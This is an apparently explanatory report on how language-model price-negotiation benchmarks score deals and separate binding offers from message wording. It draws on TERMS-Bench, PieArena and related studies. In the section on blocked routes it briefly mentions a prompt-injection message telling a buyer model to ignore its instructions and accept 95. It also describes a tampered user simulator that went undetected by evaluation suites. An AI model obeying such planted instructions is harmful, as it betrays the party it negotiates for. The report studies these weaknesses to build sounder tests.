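# Separating economic decisions from wording in simulated negotiations with language models

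## What a simulated price negotiation measures

A simulated price negotiation tests how well a computer program haggles over the price of one item with an opponent that the experimenters supply. The program is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and researchers use the test to compare models. This matters in practice because companies increasingly deploy language models as agents, programs that pursue a goal for someone over many steps.

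Grading a negotiation is harder than grading mathematics or code, where an answer is either correct or incorrect. A negotiation has an objective result, either a price or no deal, but that result depends on both parties, and only one is being tested. In some recent benchmarks (standardised tests for comparing models), a fixed formula therefore chooses each of the opponent's moves, and a language model then writes the sentence that goes with it.

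### The game

The simplest simulated price negotiation has one buyer, one seller and one item. Each party has a reservation price, which is the most the buyer will pay or the least the seller will accept. It usually reflects what the party could get elsewhere, so a deal at exactly that price leaves the party no better off than walking away. Each party knows its own reservation price but not the other's. Economists have studied bargaining with private information on both sides since the early 1980s (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026, *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*). In the tests discussed here, one party is the evaluated agent, the language model whose ability the researchers want to measure, and the other is the counterpart.

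The parties take turns, and each turn consists of an economic act and a message. The economic act is a binding move, which can be an offer at a stated price, an acceptance of the other side's last offer, or a walk-away that ends the talks. The message is the text that accompanies the act, and it commits neither party to anything. For example, a seller's economic act might be "Offer, 79" and the message "I have come a long way down for you."

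*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a benchmark built on this game. Each complete negotiation, called an episode, lasts at most ten rounds, and all prices in the standard set lie between 0 and 100. Either side may open. A buyer may only repeat or raise its last offer, and a seller may only repeat or lower its last offer. A party that wants to reject an offer and keep negotiating must make another offer. If the last round ends without an acceptance, there is no deal and neither side gains anything.

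### Keeping score

When the buyer's reservation price is higher than the seller's, the prices between the two form the bargaining zone. A deal at any price inside it leaves both parties better off than no deal. Write *s* for the seller's reservation price, *b* for the buyer's and *p* for the agreed price. The seller gains *p* − *s* and the buyer gains *b* − *p*. The two gains always add up to *b* − *s*, the width of the zone, so on price alone whatever one party wins the other gives up. The surplus share is one party's gain divided by that width:

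seller's share = (*p* − *s*) / (*b* − *s*)

buyer's share = (*b* − *p*) / (*b* − *s*)

In one episode from the TERMS-Bench logs, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, played the seller with a reservation price of 49.6. The simulated buyer's reservation price was 82.6, so the zone was 33 wide. Claude opened at 88, then came down to 83 in the second round and to 79 in the fourth, which the buyer accepted. Claude gained 79 − 49.6 = 29.4, or about 0.89 of the zone, and the buyer gained 3.6. An even split would have put the price at 66.1.

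Claude's first two offers were higher than anything the buyer could accept, the second by only 0.4. Claude couldn't know this, because it had to judge the buyer's limit from the buyer's offers and whatever the buyer's messages seemed to reveal. Claude also argued for its prices, calling 88 a fair starting point and saying, with the offer of 79, that the two sides were less than a dollar apart. None of these arguments enter the score, which is calculated only from the numbers 49.6, 82.6 and 79.

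Dividing by the width of the zone makes episodes with different stakes comparable. Zhang and colleagues also print excerpts from one episode with Google's Gemma 4 31B and another with GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model. The evaluated agent was the seller in all three episodes.

| Seller | Seller's reservation price | Buyer's reservation price | Width of zone | Deal | Seller's gain | Surplus share |
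|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.6 | 82.6 | 33.0 | 79 | 29.4 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 43.6 | 72.7 | 29.1 | 68 | 24.4 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.9 | 51.6 | 20.7 | none | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o-mini opened at 90, refused to move, and walked away after a single counter-offer, although any price between 30.9 and 51.6 would have suited both sides. Its surplus share is zero because TERMS-Bench counts a missed deal as zero. Bergemann and colleagues instead compute surplus share only over completed deals, which gives a high score to an agent that closes few deals but on good terms. Unless noted otherwise, surplus share here counts missed deals as zero.

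Nobody could work out these shares for an ordinary sale, because both parties keep their reservation prices to themselves. In an experiment, the researchers assign both prices, and they can do so even when one party is a person. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had business-school students sell a property to GPT-5, an OpenAI model. In the 68 completed negotiations they analysed, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the zone on average and the students 39.7%.

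### Why the deal rate says little

The deal rate, the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement, is the easiest statistic to collect, but it is a poor measure of bargaining skill because an agent can raise it by giving in. If Claude had accepted 50 in the episode above, it would have closed a deal and earned about a hundredth of the zone.

Zhang and colleagues ran 13 language models through the same 1,800 episodes, of which 1,200 had a bargaining zone. Twelve of the models reached a deal in at least 95% of those. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest deal rate of the models, 99.9%, and an average surplus share of 0.52. Claude Opus 4.6 closed slightly fewer deals, 99.3%, but had an average share of 0.69. A formula that uses no language model and gives up 30% of the remaining distance to its reservation price with each offer matched Doubao's 99.9% deal rate, with an average share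 of 0.39.

Tough bargaining also need not lead to fewer deals. Bergemann and colleagues had five language models play one another in both roles. The OpenAI model o3 had the largest surplus share and the highest deal rate, both as buyer and as seller. As a buyer, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded faster than any other model and had the smallest surplus share and the lowest deal rate. A theorem that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite published in 1983 implies that some missed deals are unavoidable. Under general conditions, when both sides hold private information, no voluntary and unsubsidised trading procedure can realise every worthwhile sale.

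The deal rate is misleading when no bargaining zone exists. Suppose the seller needs at least 60 and the buyer can pay at most 50. Any price would leave at least one of them worse off than walking away, and a sale at 55 would leave each of them 5 worse off, so the right outcome is no deal. Benchmark designers include such cases on purpose. They make up a third of the episodes in TERMS-Bench and a third of the listings that Bergemann and colleagues used. Zhu and colleagues included such a case in their entrance test and admitted only models that reliably walked away from it.

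When o3 was the buyer and there was no zone of possible agreement, GPT-4.1 as the seller agreed to sell at a loss in 11.5% of cases. A plain deal rate would count those sales as successes. GPT-4o-mini made the opposite error. It correctly walked away from all 600 TERMS-Bench episodes without a zone, but it also closed only 52% of the episodes where a good deal was available, a failure that the first result alone would hide. It took 0.36 of the zone in the deals it closed, so its overall surplus share was 0.19 (0.52 × 0.36). Zhang and colleagues report the two kinds of episode separately for this reason.

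### Prices in free dialogue

Experimenters can score a negotiation in these ways only if they know what each party offered and whether the other accepted. They often don't know this when the parties simply chat. For example, a seller might write that similar items go for 85, ask whether the buyer would be happier at 80 with delivery included, and then say that 79 would be fine. Bergemann and colleagues point out that a price in free dialogue may be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a reference to the market, and that the text often doesn't make clear which.

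The measured result can depend on how a reader interprets the transcript. If the seller in Claude's episode had floated 80 as a possibility, the buyer had answered "that sounds reasonable", and the conversation had stopped there, one reader would record a sale at 80 and a surplus share of 0.92, while another would record no deal and a share of zero. Measuring how fast a party concedes raises the same problem, because it requires a list of the party's actual offers. Someone has to interpret every transcript. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations, too many for people to read quickly, and they consider language models unreliable substitutes for human readers.

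Earlier designs help establish whether the parties agreed, but not which of the prices mentioned along the way were offers. In a rental-agreement benchmark from the Swiss research group EPFL dlab (2024), the strictest kind of agreement counted only if both agents used a fixed phrase. Zhu and colleagues let the parties write freely for six rounds and then require each of them to submit the final terms in a set format that a program can check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced valid output in this format only 61.9% of the time, and its invalid outputs were often correct records with added commentary. A more thorough remedy is to have agents submit every offer as a structured command, separate from the message.

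### An opponent that reads

Even when every offer is clearly labelled, a score can be hard to interpret, because in most benchmarks the counterpart is a second language model and the evaluated agent's result depends on which model that is. In the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran, o3 as the seller took 88.4% of the zone in its deals with Gemini-2.5-Flash and 67.7% in its deals with another copy of itself, over the same set of listings. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024), in *GLEE*, found the same dependence across more than 80,000 games of bargaining, price negotiation and persuasion, and concluded that no model was best in absolute terms.

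If opponents differed only in how tough they were, researchers could average over many of them, as a tournament does. But opponents also word their offers differently, which is harder to account for. Shapira and colleagues give the example of a business partner who proposes a 40–60 split and can justify it by the other side's expertise or by the resources the proposer has already put in. The money is the same either way, but the person receiving the offer may well react differently. A language model may too, and nobody has described how its willingness to accept a price changes with the wording of the offer.

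Suppose two agents play the seller in Claude's episode against such an opponent, and both offer 88, then 83, then 79. The buyer accepts 79 from the agent that writes warmly, but holds out until the price reaches 72 with the one that writes curtly. Their surplus shares are 0.89 and 0.68. The gap could reflect a persuasive skill that would work on most buyers, or a quirk of this one model that would disappear with the next version or a small change to its instructions. Zhang and colleagues describe this as confounding, because the scores cannot separate the agent's competence from the counterpart's behaviour. Even if a bargaining test should perhaps reward persuasion, experimenters would need to know what the opponent responds to in order to interpret that reward, and they do not know this when the opponent is a language model.

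TERMS-Bench uses a fixed, partly random formula as the opponent instead of a second language model, so its developers know exactly how the opponent decides and can replay any episode. The formula still needs someone to write its messages, and the agent under test still reads them. Can designers make an opponent's decisions independent of the wording of either side's messages, and what would they gain?

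## Three ways to separate the offer from the words

Many papers on negotiating language models describe separating decisions from language, but they refer to three different designs, which this report calls separate recording, separate modules and separate commitment. In separate recording, a single model writes both the offer and the message, and a program records the offer separately. In separate modules, one component chooses the economic act and another phrases it. In separate commitment, which only a few papers use, a fixed and partly random formula called a decision rule chooses the counterpart's act without receiving any text. Only separate commitment makes the counterpart's decisions independent of wording.

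### Separate recording

In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, the models acted through tool calls, which are short commands that a language model writes and a program carries out. The command `make_offer` proposes a price, and the offer stays pending until the other side responds. `respond_to_offer` accepts or rejects it, and an acceptance closes the deal at that price. `quit_negotiation` ends the talks. `send_message` delivers any text the model writes, and its specification includes the line "No direct effect on negotiation state". A model can use up to three commands in a turn, so it can send an argument and an offer together.

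With this design, the record of offers is always exact, because a price that appears only in a message never counts as an offer. Bergemann and colleagues also needed exact records to train two smaller models by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that requires a score for every practice negotiation.

Words can still influence what both sides do. After each turn, the simulator converts the commands into a short text, such as "Seller proposed $1,500", and passes it to the other model along with any message. That model reads both before it reasons privately and picks its own commands.

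A sample transcript about a used laptop shows the effect. The buyer can pay at most 850 and the seller needs at least 1,100, so no price works for both. In their formal offers, the seller asks for 1,300 and the buyer bids 800. The seller then writes "I can't go below $1,100", and the buyer answers that it can't go above 850 and quits. Neither limit appears in a formal offer, so the buyer couldn't have known from the offers alone that no deal was possible. Both statements are true, but either could have been a bluff.

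Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, use the same design in another format. Their model writes three labelled parts each turn: private reasoning, a line of dialogue, and an action such as "[BUY] $35". The simulator removes the reasoning and sends the rest to the other side. They trained a mid-sized model as a buyer. Its reward depended on the price it obtained and on whether it kept to its budget and the required format, with no separate reward for persuasive wording.

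Liu and colleagues report that the buyer nevertheless became more persuasive. Early in training it learned to open with very low bids, which led to a period of deadlocks. Its results then recovered as it learned to argue for its prices. Better arguments could raise the reward only because the seller, another language model, read them before deciding. Liu and colleagues also credit better-timed concessions, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from the words.

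### Separate modules

The older way to separate offers from words is to build the negotiator from several parts. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) wanted a program that could haggle with people over second-hand goods. They collected 6,682 conversations in which pairs of people bargained over items from Craigslist listings. The usual approach at the time was to train one neural network to generate the next sentence directly from the conversation so far, then improve its results with reinforcement learning.

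When He and colleagues tried this, the program's language became repetitive. They trained three versions, one to get a good price, one to reach a fair price and one to keep the conversation going. Each version's three most frequent sentences made up 81.6%, 100% and 100% of its output, respectively. The version trained to get a good price almost always opened with "i can pick it up" and then named its target. The rewards measured only price, fairness or length, so they did not penalize repetition.

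Their alternative has three components:

- The parser turns each incoming sentence into a dialogue act, a short code for the move it makes. "I am willing to pay $15" becomes `propose(price=15)`.
- The manager looks at the sequence of codes and the item for sale, and picks the next code.
- The generator finds a suitable sentence from the human conversations, such as "How about [price]?", and fills in the number.

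Reinforcement learning now changed only the manager, so it could not damage the sentences. The manager chose among fewer than ten kinds of move and a range of prices. People who chatted with the price-seeking version rated its behaviour 2.8 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 1.7 for the single-network version.

The price-seeking manager's strategy was still poor. It had learned to repeat its offer without conceding, which annoyed people, and only 22% of its negotiations ended in agreement. He and colleagues also built a version in which a learned component chose the kind of move and a hand-written rule set the price halfway between the two sides' current proposals. With the same kind of generator, this version reached agreement 75% of the time and scored 3.6 for human-likeness. Separate modules guarantee this kind of control because a developer can replace the strategy without changing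 the language generator.

They don't guarantee that the strategy ignores language. The manager in He and colleagues' system receives only the codes that the parser derives from the other side's sentences. These codes omit most of the tone, but they keep a price mentioned in passing and a phrase such as "come down", for which the parser has its own code.

*Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to modern language models, which write fluently but bargained badly as buyers. GPT-4 closed only 37.55% of the negotiations in which a good deal was possible. Its total profit in those negotiations was negative, so it must sometimes have paid more than its budget. The paper's system, OG-Narrator, therefore generates the buyer's offers with a deterministic formula and uses a language model only to write a sentence around each one. The buyers' deal rate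 rose from 26.67% to 88.88%, and their profits increased about tenfold. The seller was a language model that read those sentences, so their wording could still affect its decisions.

Wording has more scope to influence the decision in *FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025), a system for sellers on Xianyu, a large Chinese second-hand marketplace. Its price extractor, a language model, works out what a buyer is offering, even from a question like "How about a 20% discount?" Its policy planner, also a language model, reads the whole chat and chooses one of seven actions, such as making a counter-offer, refusing to go lower or answering a question.

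If the action requires a price, a sampler draws one at random from a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve cut off at a lower and an upper limit. The price depends on the buyer's latest offer and the lowest price the seller will accept. The system also picks a persuasion technique at random, such as creating urgency, and a language model then writes the reply. So a buyer's hard-luck story can change the action through the planner, and any price the buyer mentions can change the counter-offer through the extractor.

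FishBargain has separate modules, but its offers and acceptances are made in ordinary chat and not recorded separately, so Kong and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether a deal had occurred and at what price. The success rate rose from 55.3% for a language model alone to 69.3% for the full system. Adding only the price extractor raised it to 68.2%, so most of the improvement came from reading the numbers correctly. These figures depend on GPT-4o's interpretation of the chats, a problem that tool calls avoid.

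Designers can also combine the two kinds of separation. In *TradeWar* (2026), a benchmark for trade negotiations, a planner sets the strategy, then a generator writes a reply and, when appropriate, a structured proposal. A program checks that the proposal is valid before anyone signs it.

### Separate commitment

Under separate commitment, a decision rule must fix the counterpart's economic act before the message is written, and the rule's inputs must contain no text. The order alone isn't enough. In He et al.'s system, the manager also chooses its move before the generator writes anything, but it can still respond to what the other side said.

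The difference is easier to see in symbols. Let *a* be the counterpart's next act and *m* its next message. Let *A* stand for all earlier acts by both sides, *M* for all earlier messages, *θ* for the counterpart's private information, such as its reservation price, and *ε* for chance.

Separate recording: (*a*, *m*) = model(*θ*, *A*, *M*)

Separate modules: *a* = picker(*θ*, *A*, *M*), then *m* = writer(*a*, *A*, *M*)

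Separate commitment: *a* = rule(*θ*, *A*, *ε*), then *m* = renderer(*a*, ...)

The last rule does not include the earlier messages, *M*. The counterpart in Zhang and colleagues' TERMS-Bench works this way, with the language model GPT-5.2 as the renderer, which writes the messages.

Anyone with the code can test the guarantee by rerunning a finished negotiation with the same offers from the evaluated agent and the same random draws, but with every message deleted or rewritten. If the guarantee holds, the counterpart will make exactly the same moves. A counterpart built on separate recording or separate modules might make different moves, because its decisions can depend on *M*.

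The guarantee covers only one of the two parties. If the evaluated agent sees the counterpart's messages, their wording may change the agent's next offer, and the decision rule will then respond to that offer.

The benchmark *PrefBench* (Lei, May 2026) resembles other cases of separate commitment. In it, a language model sells a package of car options to a simulated buyer over at most five rounds. In each round, a formula that takes no text as input calculates what the package is worth to the buyer. The buyer accepts any price up to that value. If the price is higher, the buyer may reject the offer, make a counter-offer, or walk away, with the probability of walking away depending on the size of the gap.

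In PrefBench, the buyer and seller exchange no messages. The seller returns a move, a price and a short "reason", which the simulator keeps only for later inspection. The buyer returns a response and sometimes a price. PrefBench has the decision rule of separate commitment but no renderer, so it can't show how an agent reacts to tone.

It does show how an agent bargains when the other side can't use words to persuade it. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the most profitable of the three language models in the main comparison, closed 99% of its deals but earned an average of only $6,749. A policy that mostly made random offers earned $6,572, and a simple formula that opened at about 2.2 times the list price of the options and then lowered its price earned $14,774. Of DeepSeek's 7,500 negotiations, 7,408 ended in the first round. The silent buyer can't have talked the model down, so the low prices came from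 the model itself. Lei doesn't conclude that language models are bad at pricing in general, and the main runs had the models' extended reasoning switched off. A short run of 100 negotiations with a larger DeepSeek model and reasoning switched on didn't produce longer bargaining either.

### "I might go to 60"

Suppose a seller makes a formal offer of 70 and adds the message "I might go to 60". The seller's reservation price is 40, the buyer's is 80, and the buyer's last bid was 50. The seller would get 0.75 of the bargaining zone from a sale at 70 and 0.50 from a sale at 60.

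| Design | What the log contains | What the buyer can react to |
|---|---|---|
| Separate recording | An offer of 70 and, as a separate entry, the message | Both, in full |
| Separate modules | Depends on the system: at least the parser's reading of the message, and the offer of 70 if there is a formal way to make one | The parser's reading, or the whole chat |
| Separate commitment, simulated buyer | An offer of 70 and, as a separate entry, the message | The offer of 70 only |
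| No messages | An offer of 70 | The offer of 70 only |

With separate recording, the buyer can accept only 70, because that is the pending offer. But a buyer that would have accepted 70 now has a reason to bid 60. If the seller accepts the bid, the log records the correct price and surplus share, 0.50. The researchers would have to rerun the negotiation without the message to find out whether the hint caused the drop from 0.75.

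With separate modules, much depends on how the parser handles the word "might". The parser of He and colleagues treats a number as a price if it has a dollar sign, or if the words around it also appear next to prices in the training conversations and the number isn't far above the list price. It then classifies a new price as a counter-offer. It has no rule for hypothetical prices, so the message would probably become `counter(price=60)`, the same code as a firm offer of 60. A manager that splits the difference would then bid 55, halfway between 50 and 60. If it used the formal offer of 70 instead, it would bid 60. A planner that reads the whole chat, like the one in FishBargain, might detect the hedge, but its developers couldn't predict its response.

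With separate commitment, the simulated buyer's rule receives the number 70. The buyer then accepts, bids again or walks away with the same probabilities whether the seller wrote the careless hint, a brilliant argument or nothing at all.

The roles can also be reversed. If the simulated counterpart is the seller and its renderer writes "I might go to 60" next to an offer of 70, the log still contains the right offer. But the evaluated buyer has read a hint that did not come from the decision rule, and the rule may not allow a price of 60.

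### From better negotiators to better tests

Xia and colleagues, Kong and colleagues, and He and colleagues all separated decisions from wording inside the agent they were trying to improve. Meta did the same with Cicero, which reached human-level play in the board game Diplomacy in 2022 by pairing a planning module with a language model. Zhang and colleagues instead made the separation in the opponent, which they used to test other people's agents. Bergemann and colleagues' environment serves as a benchmark and can also be used to train agents.

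The change of purpose affects how much one objection matters. Liu and colleagues criticise systems like OG-Narrator because an external component does the bidding, which leaves the language model with no strategy of its own. This criticism is right when the system is used to test language models. Profits rose with every model that Xia and colleagues plugged into OG-Narrator, even one without the usual training to behave as an assistant, which suggests that most of the gain came from the formula. We would therefore learn little from a high score about the model that wrote the sentences.

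The objection is much weaker when the formula runs the counterpart, because nobody is grading the counterpart. Its developers can take strategic decisions away from the language model without invalidating the measurement.

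## Which confounding the separation removes

A measured difference is confounded when it could come from a cause other than the one under study. In a negotiation benchmark, the difference is usually a gap between two agents' surplus shares, and the cause under study is their bargaining skill. A decision rule that receives no text removes only some of the other possible causes, and TERMS-Bench keeps one link between tone and price by design.

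### Charming agents and soft opponents

A factor confounds a comparison of two agents if it differs between their negotiations, affects the surplus share, and isn't part of the skill that researchers want to measure. Some of these factors are easy to remove. An agent that happened to meet more urgent counterparts would look more skilled than it is, so Zhang and colleagues give every agent the same episodes, with the same reservation prices, hidden types and random draws. A counterpart's hidden type consists of its reservation price, its urgency and its stance, a bargaining style that can be conciliatory, neutral or aggressive.

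The counterpart's reactions are harder to hold constant. If a language model plays the buyer and raises its bids for a charming seller, a reader can't tell from the transcript whether the seller was unusually persuasive or the buyer would have given in to anyone.

When two sellers face the same buyer, the buyer's general tendency to concede can't explain a gap between their results, because both sellers would benefit from it. The gap could still arise because the buyer's model happens to concede to one seller's wording, as described earlier.

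Favouritism of this kind is hard to detect. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) examines user simulators, which are language models that play the customer in tests of AI agents. The researchers altered a simulator so that it gave one chosen agent more favourable feedback. This shifted the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the four existing evaluation suites they tried detected the change.

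Scores can also change with the choice of simulator, even when nobody has tampered with it. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the success rate of one agent, GPT-4o, differed by nearly 9 percentage points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. *GAUGE* (2026) reports a mean reward of 0.32 with a Claude Sonnet model as the customer and 0.21 with GPT-5.4, on identical tasks. The ranking of its 25 agents nevertheless stayed broadly the same, although it was much less reliable among the top 11, which were close together. The choice of simulator may therefore affect a broad ranking less than it affects the scores themselves or a choice between two good agents.

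*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that an experiment on simulated people is in effect an observational study, because the groups may differ in more than the treatment. In one of its tests, an agent praises or criticizes a book or film, and a simulated user then says how likely they are to read or watch it. The researchers also ask the simulated users about their politics, race, income and religion. A real person's income doesn't depend on how an agent describes a film, but a language model may fill in details that its instructions leave open, and fill them in differently for an enthusiastic agent than for a critical one. A simulated buyer's patience could vary in the same way, and researchers comparing two sellers would then also be comparing two different buyers.

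Removing confounding doesn't make a test realistic. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same tasks and found the simulators more cooperative and more uniform. It concludes that success with a simulator shows only that an agent can handle that simulator. Likewise, success against a decision rule shows only that an agent can handle that rule, even if the rule lets researchers compare agents cleanly.

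### The exact guarantee

If the counterpart's hidden type, the random draws, and the evaluated agent's economic acts in every round (including its prices) stay the same, then changing what either side writes will not change the counterpart's acts, the final price or the surplus share.

This follows round by round from the rule's inputs. If two versions of a negotiation differ only in their messages and the evaluated agent opens, the rule receives the same first-round inputs in both: the hidden type, the agent's offer, the round number and a random draw. It therefore returns the same act. In the second round it also receives the first-round acts, which were the same, so its second act is the same too. The argument repeats until somebody accepts or walks away, or the rounds run out. It also holds when the counterpart opens, because the rule then starts without an offer from the agent in either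 version.

The proof assumes that the random draws don't depend on the text. If the rule and the renderer took random numbers from one shared sequence, generating a different message could use more of them and change every later price. Designers therefore have to give each its own sequence or fix the rule's draws in advance.

It also assumes that the agent's acts stay the same when its wording changes. In TERMS-Bench, the agent returns its decision, price and message in separate fields. If a program can't read the reply at all, for example because of a stray bracket in the message, it substitutes an act: it accepts the counterpart's standing offer if that is at least as good as no deal, and otherwise offers the agent's own reservation price, at which the agent gains nothing. So wording could change a result without persuading the counterpart. The guarantee still holds, because the agent's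 act has changed, but a researcher who ignored the substitution would misread the score. Zhang and colleagues record each case as a violation, and their detailed breakdown of ten language models shows none.

In the Claude episode described earlier, the buyer could pay at most 82.6. A polite seller and a rude one could each follow a script that offers 88, then 83, then 79 in the same rounds. The polite seller would thank the buyer for its patience, while the rude one would call the buyer's bids an insult. With the same random draws, both would sell at 79 and take 0.89 of the zone.

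This result holds even though acceptance is partly random. According to the published formula, a buyer with a neutral stance and medium urgency would accept an offer of 79 in the fourth round about half the time. If the same random draws are used for both sellers, the buyer accepts both offers or neither. If new draws are used for each seller, the buyer may accept one offer and reject the other, but rudeness doesn't change the probability of acceptance.

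### Two blocked routes

Words and prices could be linked in five ways that matter for the comparison of agents.

| Possible link | In TERMS-Bench |
|---|---|
| The renderer's phrasing directly changes the counterpart's price | Blocked |
| The evaluated agent's phrasing directly changes the counterpart's price | Blocked |
| The counterpart's phrasing changes the evaluated agent's next move | Open |
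| The evaluated agent's phrasing changes the renderer's reply, which changes the agent's next move | Open |
| The counterpart's hidden stance shapes both its prices and its tone | Kept on purpose |

If a single language model both set the counterpart's prices and wrote its messages, its phrasing could affect its later prices. After writing "I can't do much better than this", the model might hold its price in the next round to stay consistent with that statement. In TERMS-Bench, the rule calculates the next price from the previous price, regardless of how the renderer described it. Replacing GPT-5.2 with a blunter renderer would therefore not change the scores of the two scripted sellers.

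The evaluated agent's phrasing has no direct effect either, as the example of "I might go to 60" showed. A message telling the buyer to ignore its instructions and accept 95 might work on a language model, but it isn't passed to the rule.

Zhang and colleagues write in an appendix that the agent's messages "may influence counterpart behavior through the cue layer", the step that picks the tone labels for the renderer. This seems to contradict the point above, but in the published formulas the messages don't affect the labels. There are two labels, one for the message's sentiment and one for its bargaining posture, such as firm or ready to compromise. Both depend on the counterpart's stance and chance. The posture label also depends on the counterpart's act, the size of its latest concession and the round number. In some settings, both labels are constant.

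The sentence may be left over from an earlier design, or it may refer loosely to the renderer, which receives the agent's last message. Either way, the labels don't directly influence the counterpart's prices, because the simulator draws the labels after it has fixed the act and never uses them in a later decision.

The paper's general definition of the counterpart is also looser than its formulas, because it lets the counterpart's behaviour depend on the public history, which includes the agent's messages. The formulas use only the prices and round numbers from that history, and the guarantee comes from the formulas. Another benchmark built on the same general framework could therefore lack the guarantee.

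### How alike the counterpart behaves

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the counterpart treats agents alike. They used episodes that had a bargaining zone and no shift in the buyer's urgency, and in which the evaluated agent was the seller and made the first offer. For each of the 13 language models, they averaged the simulated buyer's price in each round. On a price scale of 0 to 100, the standard deviation of these averages across models was 0.80 in round 2, 1.35 in round 3 and 3.40 in round 4, and it grew to as much as 12 by round 9. They conclude that the counterpart reacts uniformly and that differences at closing are due to the agent.

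Much of the uniformity in the early prices is built into the simulator. The buyer's first price comes from a formula that ignores the seller's offers, and its second price doesn't yet take the seller's concessions into account. With matched draws, the first two prices should therefore be identical across models in any episode that is still running. A large spread in round 2 would have pointed to a bug, such as different reservation prices for different models. The spread of 0.80 presumably arises because different models had closed different episodes by then, so each average covers a different set of buyers.

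The later growth isn't a sign of unfairness either. Few episodes last until round 9, and those that do tend to be hard cases, so the averages cover small and different sets of buyers. The rule, which is the same for every agent, is also designed to produce different bids in response to different offers. In one of the more reactive settings, a neutral buyer of medium urgency normally closes 26% of the remaining distance to its reservation price with each bid. It closes only 17% against a seller that has been giving up 10 points a round, and an aggressive buyer facing that seller stops raising its bids, apart from random noise.

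The check can't show that the counterpart ignores wording, because the 13 models differed in both their offers and their messages, and a buyer that responded mildly to tone might have produced similar averages. The check also covers only one of twelve combinations of role, opener and type of episode. The direct test is to replay negotiations with rewritten messages, as described earlier. The guarantee that the counterpart ignores wording depends on the formulas and on whether the code follows them.

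### Two routes that stay open

The evaluated agent still reads the counterpart's messages, so their wording can affect the counterpart's later offers, but only through the agent's own decisions. Suppose a simulated seller offers 70, and the renderer could write either "I'd really like to make this work at 70" or "It's 70, and I don't have all day." The agent, as buyer, might bid 60 after the first message and 65 after the second. The rule that sets the seller's prices would then respond to different bids.

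Unlike a language-model buyer's bias towards one seller, an agent's reaction to a friendly or impatient message is part of how well it negotiates, so a benchmark may reasonably measure it. But this benchmark measures the reaction to only one writer. If another model replaced GPT-5.2 as the renderer, an agent sensitive to tone might score better or worse, while an agent that looks only at prices would score the same. Their ranking could therefore change even though every agent still faced the same renderer. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 throughout, so their results don't show how much the scores depend on the choice of renderer.

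The second open route starts with the agent's own message. The renderer receives the conversation so far and the agent's latest message, and is instructed to respond briefly to that message. Suppose the polite seller and the rude seller are now live agents with the same pricing habits, instead of a script. Their first offers are equal, and so is the buyer's first bid. But the renderer answers an insult in one case and a courtesy in the other, and it may well write a cooler reply to the insult, even with the same tone labels. After reading that reply, the rude seller perhaps stays at 88 when it would otherwise have offered 83, and prices in the two negotiations can differ from then on.

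The effect may last longer than one round, because the agent sees the messages from the last six rounds each time it decides. It also complicates the comparison of agents, because the two sellers no longer receive the same messages, and the difference depends partly on how GPT-5.2 responds to rudeness. A designer could close this loop by hiding the agent's messages from the renderer, which would still receive the act, the price and the tone labels. The replies would then sound less natural, since they couldn't answer a question or acknowledge an argument. The first route would also remain, because the agent would still read whatever the renderer wrote.

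The renderer's wording can change the outcome of a negotiation when the evaluated agent is free to react to it, as it is in every scored negotiation. Zhang and colleagues compared runs with and without messages and found different surplus shares. Their statement that the renderer "cannot alter economic outcomes" is true only of the counterpart's decisions, or of a whole negotiation if the evaluated agent's acts are held fixed.

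### Tone as evidence

The remaining link between the counterpart's prices and its tone is its stance, which influences both. At medium urgency, and if the agent hasn't recently conceded, a conciliatory counterpart closes 36% of the remaining distance to its reservation price with each new offer, and an aggressive one closes 16%. For example, if a seller needs at least 40 and is currently asking 80, its next price before random noise will be about 66 if it is conciliatory and about 74 if it is aggressive. In the settings with reliable cues, the conciliatory seller is also more likely to sound friendly.

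Designers could break this link by choosing the tone at random. They keep it because a negotiator should be able to learn something from how the other side talks. In the settings with reliable cues, the simulator picks a positive sentiment label about 75% of the time for a conciliatory counterpart, 25% for a neutral one and 2% for an aggressive one. If the three stances were equally likely beforehand, a single positive label raises the probability of a conciliatory counterpart from 33% to 73%:

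0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 + 0.02) ≈ 0.73

A second positive label would raise the probability to about 90%. The agent sees only the message and has to guess the label, so in practice it learns somewhat less from the sentiment than it would from the label itself. With deliberately noisy cues, one positive label raises the probability only to 49%.

A friendly tone is useful information, but it isn't a reason to give in. In TERMS-Bench, conciliatory counterparts become more willing to accept a feasible offer when the agent has conceded little, except in the setting designed for hardball bargaining. Aggressive counterparts become less willing when the agent has conceded little. An agent that correctly recognised a conciliatory counterpart would therefore usually do better to hold firm.

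The same link can mislead a researcher who studies the logs. Stance influences both tone and concessions, so friendly messages will tend to accompany large concessions, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the friendliness caused them. This is a textbook case of confounding. Price also influences tone, because a large concession makes a compromise-minded posture label more likely. If every friendly message were rewritten as a hostile one, with the agent's acts held fixed, the counterpart's concessions would not change.

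To study the effect of tone, researchers have to vary it while holding the decision rule constant, which TERMS-Bench does with pairs of settings. Its "Candid" and "Taciturn" counterparts use the same rule for prices and acceptances, but Candid's labels reflect its stance, while Taciturn's are always neutral in sentiment and firm in posture. If an agent does better against one than the other over many episodes, the difference must originate in what the agent reads, since the price and acceptance rule is the same.

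## How tone still changes results through the agent that reads it

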